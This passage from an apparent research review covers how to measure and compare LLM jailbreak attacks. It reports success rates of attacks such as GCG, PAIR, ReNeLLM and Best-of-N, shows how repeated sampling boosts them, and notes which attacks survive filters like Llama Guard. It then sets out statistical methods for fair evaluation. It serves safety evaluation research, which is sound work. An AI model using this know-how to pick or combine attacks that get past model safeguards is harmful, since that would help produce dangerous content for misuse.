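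He et al. conclude that no attack using an attacker model is efficient in both target calls and attacker-model calls, but their results on Llama 3.1 70B only weakly support this. With Mistral as the attacker model, ReNeLLM reached a 60% success rate on HarmBench with one target call and 3.83 attacker-model calls. PAIR needed seven target calls and 3.79 attacker-model calls, only 0.04 fewer than ReNeLLM.

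### Dividing computation between search and sampling

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it to find a better prompt or to sample more answers. Beyer and colleagues tested this trade-off with PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge, and BEAST, which builds an appended string token by token. They kept every prompt from each search and sampled many answers to each at temperature 0.7. They could then calculate the result of stopping the search at any step and sampling any number of answers.

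These attacks usually use nearly all their compute on the search and then generate one greedy answer. Moving compute from search to sampling raised the ASR by up to 37 percentage points at equal FLOPs, or reached the same ASR with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs. PAIR gained less because it already samples an answer at each of its 20 steps. Sampling only at the end worked about as well as sampling throughout the search.

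The gains are large because generating an answer takes little computation. One GCG step takes as much computation as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens, so a 250-step search takes as much as 23,000 answers. Drawing 100 answers at the end instead of one adds only 0.4% to the total.

Prompt search and sampling also strengthen each other. The chance that at least one of K answers succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is close to p × K when p × K is small. A better prompt raises p and more sampling raises K. In this range, doubling either one roughly doubles the chance of success, so it is more efficient to double whichever takes less computation. Going from one answer to two takes far less computation than a GCG step. Going from 100 to 200 takes about as much as one step, and from then on further search can be the better use of computation. This fits the finding that sampling 100 to 200 answers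 matched the harm score of the usual attack with the least computation. Higher harm scores took more samples, often close to the maximum of 500.

The next table compares sampling from the unchanged request with sampling after a 250-step GCG search. The last two models have extra protection. One uses circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. The other is the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues trained to recover from harmful openings.

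| Target model | Unchanged request, 1 answer | Unchanged request, 1,000 answers | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 45% | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 61% | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery training | 0% | 9% | 4% | 52% |

On the Llama 2 model, neither method succeeded often alone, but together they succeeded on half of the requests. Circuit breakers resisted the combination. On Llama 3.1, the search raised the attack success rate from 61% to 79% but used about 23 times the budget of sampling 1,000 answers to the unchanged request.

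Prompt-based and decoding-based jailbreaks can therefore complement each other, so an attacker who controls both the prompt and the sampling has no reason to choose only one. The experiment supports this only for repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature, because Beyer and colleagues did not combine prompt search with searching over sampling settings or steering token probabilities.

Sampling can also change which model looks safer, as the earlier reversal between Gemma and Llama under GCG showed, and so can the choice of attack. With either one or 50 answers, Llama 3.1 was more vulnerable than Gemma to BEAST but less vulnerable to PAIR.

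Two people checked 400 answers the judge had marked as harmful and found that only 54% to 59% were. Correcting for this lowered GCG's ASR on Llama 3.1 from 65% to 62% with 50 answers per request, and from 32% to 25% with one, in a comparison with a different compute budget. The correction is small with 50 answers because most successful requests had several flagged answers. It assumes the judge's mistakes are independent.

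Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Extra sampling also helped in a smaller test with BEAST and PAIR on Llama 3.1 70B.

### What prompt search improves

Beyer and colleagues found that answers fall into roughly three groups: refusals, answers that comply but are incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. GCG's search on Llama 3.1 made refusals less common, but the share of harmful answers among the remaining answers hardly changed.

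The reason for this pattern is unknown. The team first suspected GCG's objective, which rewards a compliant opening and ignores what follows, but the judge-guided version, which rewards harmful content directly, showed almost the same pattern. On the Llama 2 model with recovery training, however, GCG also raised the share of harmful answers among non-refusals.

Many searches did not reduce refusals much. When the team sampled 50 answers to each step's prompt, only GCG's prompts clearly improved on the first one across models. AutoDAN had little room to improve on two models because its handwritten starting prompts already worked well. PAIR's prompts improved a little, so part of its success may come from making 20 attempts and not from better prompts. This would also help explain why Best-of-N, which does not use the results of earlier attempts, did so well compared with PAIR at 100 calls.

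### Do other benchmarks agree?

In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attacks and five defences with a framework called Security Cube. They used 200 HarmBench requests and ten models from 2023 to 2025, at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4o and Llama Guard judged the answers, and people settled disagreements. The researchers limited conversations to 20 turns but kept each attack's settings from its original paper, so the budgets were unequal.

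Seven attacks appear in both this study and the one by He and colleagues. The table gives their average ASRs on HarmBench.

| Attack | He and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 66.6% |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | 54.6% |
| CipherChat | 88.5% | 27.4% |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 18.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 40.2% |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 50.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 52.2% |

ReNeLLM and CodeAttack come first and second in both. The other five are in almost the opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.9.

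The budget explains some of the gap for Best-of-N. Hughes and colleagues originally allowed up to 10,000 attempts. Xu and colleagues must have used far fewer in their cost test on Llama 3 8B, because Best-of-N averaged 28,781 tokens per request, which would be fewer than three tokens per attempt if there had been 10,000. But with only five calls in the other study, Best-of-N succeeded on 43.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 11% on Llama 3 8B in Xu and colleagues' test. Differences between the models and judges probably explain much of the rest, and Schwinn and colleagues' audit found that judge errors can greatly inflate Best-of-N's success rate.

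A simpler explanation for ReNeLLM's lower ASR in this study may be that its results vary between attempts. Xu and colleagues made ten attack prompts for each of 12 questions, and ReNeLLM was the least consistent attack, with an average standard deviation of 0.44. For results that are either 0 or 1, this corresponds to a success rate of about 26% or 74% per attempt. Even at 26%, ten attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so an attack that looks unreliable in a single run can be very strong with a larger budget. An attack that always fails would also count as stable by this measure, so standard deviation is a poor guide to quality by itself.

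The cost test also shows how much token use can differ between attacks with similar success rates. The last column divides the average number of tokens by the ASR on the same model, which assumes that the requests in the cost test were typical. LLM-Adaptive is another name for LAA, and ActorBreaker steers a conversation towards the harmful request over several turns.

| Attack | ASR on Llama 3 8B | Tokens per request | Seconds per request | Tokens per success |
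|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 57.5% | 889 | 15 | 1,500 |
| ReNeLLM | 66.0% | 5,682 | 48 | 8,600 |
| ActorBreaker | 68.0% | 81,789 | 336 | 120,000 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.0% | 57,205 | 428 | 143,000 |
| PAIR | 37.0% | 74,162 | 112 | 200,000 |
| Best-of-N | 11.0% | 28,781 | 127 | 262,000 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 97.0% | 444,005 | 668 | 458,000 |

LLM-Adaptive has the highest ASR but also the highest cost, about 300 times that of CodeAttack per success. It works on fewer models than CodeAttack. Its ASR is at least 91% on six of the ten models and at most 5% on the other four, while CodeAttack's is between 28% and 80% on all ten. ReNeLLM's low cost is consistent with the token counts from Fang and colleagues, who also found PAIR expensive.

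Defences can change the ranking of attacks again. With Llama Guard filtering for Llama 3 8B, the ASR of LLM-Adaptive and Best-of-N fell to zero, and CodeAttack's fell to about 4%. PAIR's stayed at 37%, and ReNeLLM's fell only to 48%. A filter that recognises the original request would probably also block every attempt at plain repeated sampling, because the prompt never changes.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, a framework with 19 attacks, and tested them on 49 models with JailbreakBench requests. An attack counted as successful only if the judge scored the answer 10 out of 10. A random search from the same paper as LAA had the highest average ASR, at 24%. AIM, an old role-play template, followed at 15%, and a method that puts the request in the past tense reached 13%. Simple prompts again did better than most of the complex attacks.

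These low rates partly reflect the strict threshold, and the study did not equalise budgets. Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate the prompts for every attack that adapts its prompts. This keeps the attacker model constant but may weaken attacks that normally search on the target. They report token use for defences but not for attacks, so their results cannot show which attack achieves the most success for the tokens it uses.

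### Evidence on newer models

The strong results for templates and Best-of-N do not carry over to newer commercial models. He et al. tested four existing attacks on 100 JailbreakBench requests with up to 20 calls to the target model, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The harm score uses the StrongREJECT rubric and includes failed requests.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average ASR | Average harm score |
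|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% | 0.33 |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% | 0.43 |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% | 0.10 |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% | 0.12 |

Under the same conditions, CodeAttack succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests to the two gpt-oss models, and Best-of-N on 33% and 36%. So the newer models resist both attacks much better, and the drop is not due to the judge or the smaller budget. Best-of-N might still catch up with more calls, as it did on the older models.

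ReNeLLM and TAP have almost the same average attack success rate (ASR), but each does much better than the other on some models. TAP's answers were rated more harmful, while ReNeLLM made about half as many calls to the attacker model.

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests cover newer models but answer a different question. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports results for 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that experts put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

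| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On the two vulnerable models, an expert's combination was at least 12 times as likely to work as a random one. Knowing which techniques work well together can therefore save many attempts, but counting calls to the target model doesn't account for this human knowledge.

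The tests exclude attacks that revise a prompt in response to the target model, such as GCG, PAIR and TAP. They also include no decoding-based attacks, since all the techniques change the model's input. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that these models resist fixed combinations of known techniques, but not how they would hold up against an adaptive search or many samples of the same request.

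## How should a fair comparison be set up?

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same access to the target model, the same budget and the same definition of success. Access comes first because it determines which attacks are possible. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can change any part of its decoding, while a customer of a hosted model can change only what the provider exposes, which in 2026 is very little for the main providers.

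### Decoding controls on hosted models

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, customers must leave out temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers. They can switch reasoning off on some cheaper models, such as GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has similar instructions for temperature, top-p and top-k, and Anthropic's interface also rejects prefilled answers. Google has deprecated the same three settings, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores them. Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6.

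Documentation can overstate what a customer controls. In March 2026, Google's cloud reference still listed fields for token probabilities. It also listed temperature, top-k and top-p, which some newer models ignore, so a particular model may not use every listed field.

On hosted models with these limits, an attacker cannot search over sampling settings or steer token probabilities. Repeated sampling is the main decoding-based method left, because a customer can still send the same prompt more than once.

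Ignored settings can also mislead researchers. Suppose a team sends each request to Gemini 3.6 Flash at 49 temperatures and keeps the most harmful answer. The team would see no error and might report a successful search over temperatures, but it would have drawn 49 answers under one setting.

Researchers also lose the option of setting the temperature to zero, which He and colleagues used to justify trying each fixed template only once. A template may then get a different answer each time, so it should have as many attempts as any other attack.

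### Fine-tuning as a comparator

An attacker who can change an open model's decoding can usually fine-tune the model as well. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning the target model succeeded about as often as their decoding-based attack. A decoding-based attack on an open model therefore matters most if it works better than fine-tuning, needs fewer resources, or runs on hardware that cannot train the model.

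Whether fine-tuning or repeated sampling takes less computation depends on the number of requests. If fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model means processing 250,000 tokens, the training takes about 12,000 TFLOPs by the formula given earlier. The fine-tuned model then needs one 250-token answer per request, which takes 4 TFLOPs. Drawing 392 such answers from the original model takes about 1,600 TFLOPs per request, so fine-tuning takes less computation in total from the eighth request onwards. The size of the training run is an assumption, and a larger run would raise the number of requests needed.

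Chouldechova and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their framework because it needs a different experimental setup. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of prompting, where the attacker may have no access to the weights, but less so for a study of attacks that require them.

### Open models and hosted services

A jailbreak's score on an open model is weak evidence of how it will perform on a hosted model with output filters. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 models generate answers, and the classifiers can block an answer or pause it for several seconds. Anthropic also runs safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2. Its customers can choose to have declined requests sent automatically to an older Claude model, so testers who use that option need to record which model wrote each answer.

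A filter can change the result considerably. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being harmful, and a filter misses 5% of harmful answers. A single answer would then succeed 3% of the time. With 20 answers per request, the ASR would be 46% if the misses were random, but at most 5% if the filter always made the same decision on every answer to a given request. The open model's score does not show which case is closer to the truth.

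### Before the test

Researchers should begin with a threat model, a description of what the attacker can see and change, what resources the attacker has, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues divide it into a success criterion, a population of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack. The measured attack success rate (ASR) then estimates the chance of success across that population.

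The judge only approximates the success criterion, and even a precise criterion can be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Everyone could apply that rule consistently, but it would measure nothing useful.

The right criterion depends on the type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that harassing text may itself do the damage, while instructions may need to be correct and usable before they help anyone. A study that covers both types needs a separate criterion for each.

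The threat model should also state whether the attacker can tune the attack on the test requests. Suppose 49 sampling settings all have a true one-shot ASR of 20%, and a team tests each on 50 requests. If the results are independent, the highest measured ASR will average about 33% by chance. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one group of requests and measuring its ASR on another.

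The next step is to choose requests that would cause harm if a model fulfilled them. Researchers can check this by asking whether a complete answer would meet the success criterion. Some of Chu and colleagues' 160 questions fail this check. In the adult content category, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Answering them would not break the providers' rules under any reasonable reading.

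Many of the questions on political activities have a different problem, because they only ask whether the model can do something. One asks whether it can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3's reply was an offer to help with a marketing campaign and a request for more details. That reply was harmless, so it should not count as a jailbreak.

Several other properties of the test set affect the comparison:

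- **Near-duplicates.** Ten versions of the same request provide little more information than one. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of AdvBench chosen to avoid this.
- **Difficulty.** Chouldechova and colleagues warn that differences between categories of harm may only reflect how hard the requests are. They liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another.
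- **Exposure in training.** If a developer has trained a model on a public test set, the results no longer show how it handles new requests. This could bias a comparison of the two families, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact wording might resist repeated sampling and still answer a reworded version. Unpublished requests avoid the problem.

### During the test

Both attacks should have the same budget, measured in a unit that fits the threat model, such as calls to the target for a hosted model or FLOPs for an open one. Researchers should report the attack success rate at several budgets. As a baseline, they should also sample the unmodified requests, using the same settings and number of answers as the attack.

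One large run of repeated sampling can supply the results for smaller budgets. If c of N answers to a request are successes, the chance that K answers picked at random from those N include at least one success is

1 − C(N − c, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5 successes among 100 answers, the estimate for K = 10 is 42%. Averaging over all requests gives the best-of-10 ASR without another run. For attacks that adapt their prompts, such as PAIR, researchers have to follow the original order instead.

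The stopping rule also affects what researchers can learn afterwards. He and colleagues stop each attack when the judge reports a success, which saves many calls. But if the judge is wrong, researchers can't tell whether a later answer would have been a real success. Continuing to the full budget takes more calls but lets a second judge score the same complete set of answers.

Researchers should save every answer, including refusals and answers that a filter cut short. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also recording the prompts in order, the model version, all settings, failed calls, retries and the scores that caused a search to stop. If a study used a poor judge or counting rule, these records can allow researchers to rescore or recount its results. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail they needed.

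### After the test

The same judge should score all answers from both attacks against the base request. The judge should not be a model that guided either attack, because a search can produce answers that score highly with that model but aren't useful. This also applies to decoding-based attacks that use a scoring model to pick one answer from hundreds.

Researchers need to check the judge separately for each attack family and target model, since its error rates can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the original LAA experiments, where a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The LAA team also noticed that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones, which rarely happened with other models.

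Reviewers should read both accepted and rejected answers without knowing which attack produced them, because that knowledge could influence their labels.

A check of the judge that is large enough for single answers may be too small for best-of-K ASR. Suppose people label 100 answers as failures and the judge correctly rejects them all. A judge with a false positive rate of 3% would still pass this check about 5% of the time, because 0.97^100 is about 0.05. If its errors were independent, that judge would have a 78% chance of marking at least one of 50 failed answers to the same request as a success. For attacks that draw many answers, people should therefore also review the answers behind the reported successes.

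Finally, researchers should report output quality and speed alongside the ASR, because an average quality score can mix complete answers with refusals. They also need to decide in advance which answer to score for each request, because an attack that draws 100 answers has more chances of getting one high score. He et al. score the first successful answer, or the last answer if none succeeded.

The resources counted for each attack should include preparation, helper models and any judging the attacker needs. Nguyen and colleagues advise against combining all the measures into one figure, since that would hide whether an attack uses few resources, works reliably or causes harm.

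### How precise is a success rate?

In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the rewriting attack succeeded on 32 of 50 requests to Vicuna-7B, an ASR of 64%. With a different 50 requests of the same kind, the result would probably have been somewhat different. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the test many times with new random requests, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For n requests, a simple approximation is

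ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / n)

Here that gives

0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 50) = 0.64 ± 0.13

so the interval runs from about 51% to 77%. With 200 requests it would be about 7 points either side of 64%, and with 1,000 about 3 points. Halving the width takes four times as many requests.

The approximation fails when the measured ASR is near 0% or 100%. With no successes in 50 requests, it gives an interval containing only zero, even though an attack with a true ASR of 6% would produce that result about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, handles such cases better.

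The interval also does not account for the judge's mistakes, and it assumes that the results for different requests are independent. Using one GCG string on every request breaks that assumption, because one lucky search can raise all 50 results together. Researchers can measure this effect by repeating the whole attack, including the search, but not by only drawing more answers with the same string.

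### Testing both attacks on the same requests

A fair comparison uses the same requests for both attacks. Some requests are much easier than others, so if each attack gets its own set, one may win because its set happened to be easier. Using the same requests also makes a paired comparison possible, in which researchers look at the two results for each request together.

The following data are invented. Attack A succeeds on 32 of 50 requests (64%), and attack B on 24 of the same 50 (48%).

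| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 22 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 16 |

Ignoring the pairing gives an estimated difference of 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 35, which includes zero and is therefore consistent with no difference.

The paired analysis focuses on the 12 requests where only one attack succeeded. The other 38 give no information about which attack is better. If the attacks were equally strong, each of the 12 requests would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. A won 10 of them. The chance of a split at least that uneven in either direction is

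2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 3.9%

where 66, 12 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11 and 12 wins, and 4,096 is the number of possible outcomes of 12 coin tosses. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. By the usual 5% threshold, A has a higher ASR than B, and the paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 29 points.

The totals alone are not enough to reach this result. Suppose both attacks succeeded on 14 requests, only A on 18, only B on 10, and neither on 8. The ASRs would still be 64% and 48%, but two equally strong attacks would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 about 18% of the time. Papers therefore need to report the result for every request.

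Detecting small differences takes far more data. If two attacks disagree on 24% of requests, as in the first example, researchers need about 750 requests for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. HarmBench has only 400 textual behaviours. Comparing many attacks also raises the risk of false positives. Eight attacks make 28 pairs, and with a 5% significance threshold, one or two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all eight attacks were equally strong. Researchers should use a stricter threshold or choose the most important comparisons in advance.

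Results also vary between runs because the attacks involve randomness. With several complete runs, researchers can average each attack's results for each request, then resample the requests, keeping the two attacks' averages for each request paired. This gives a confidence interval for the difference between the attacks without counting repeated runs on one request as separate requests.

### When a smaller test is enough

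One objection to the full procedure is that it takes too many resources, especially when a tester may need only a single failure. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for tests that serve as an "existence proof", which look for examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how often it occurs.

One confirmed failure is enough to disprove a claim that a model never gives a certain kind of help. It can also give developers an example to investigate, or justify delaying a release if the harm is severe enough. None of these uses requires equal budgets or a confidence interval, but someone still has to check that the answer is harmful.

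A small test that finds no jailbreak is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have been too short. A single success also cannot show that one attack is stronger than another, that one family of attacks outperforms the other, or that a new safeguard has reduced the risk. Those claims are comparisons of rates, so they need matched conditions and enough requests.

Generating the answers may be a small part of the cost. Suppose a team tests two attacks and the repeated-sampling baseline on 200 requests, and each method generates 50 answers of 250 tokens per request. The 30,000 answers would total 7.5 million output tokens. They would cost $300 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. This excludes any reasoning tokens and the cost of finding the attack prompts.

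If two people each label 600 of those answers at one minute per answer, the labelling takes 20 hours in total and costs $2,000 at $100 an hour. A team with less money could test fewer attacks, or present the results as one experiment without claiming that either attack is better in general.
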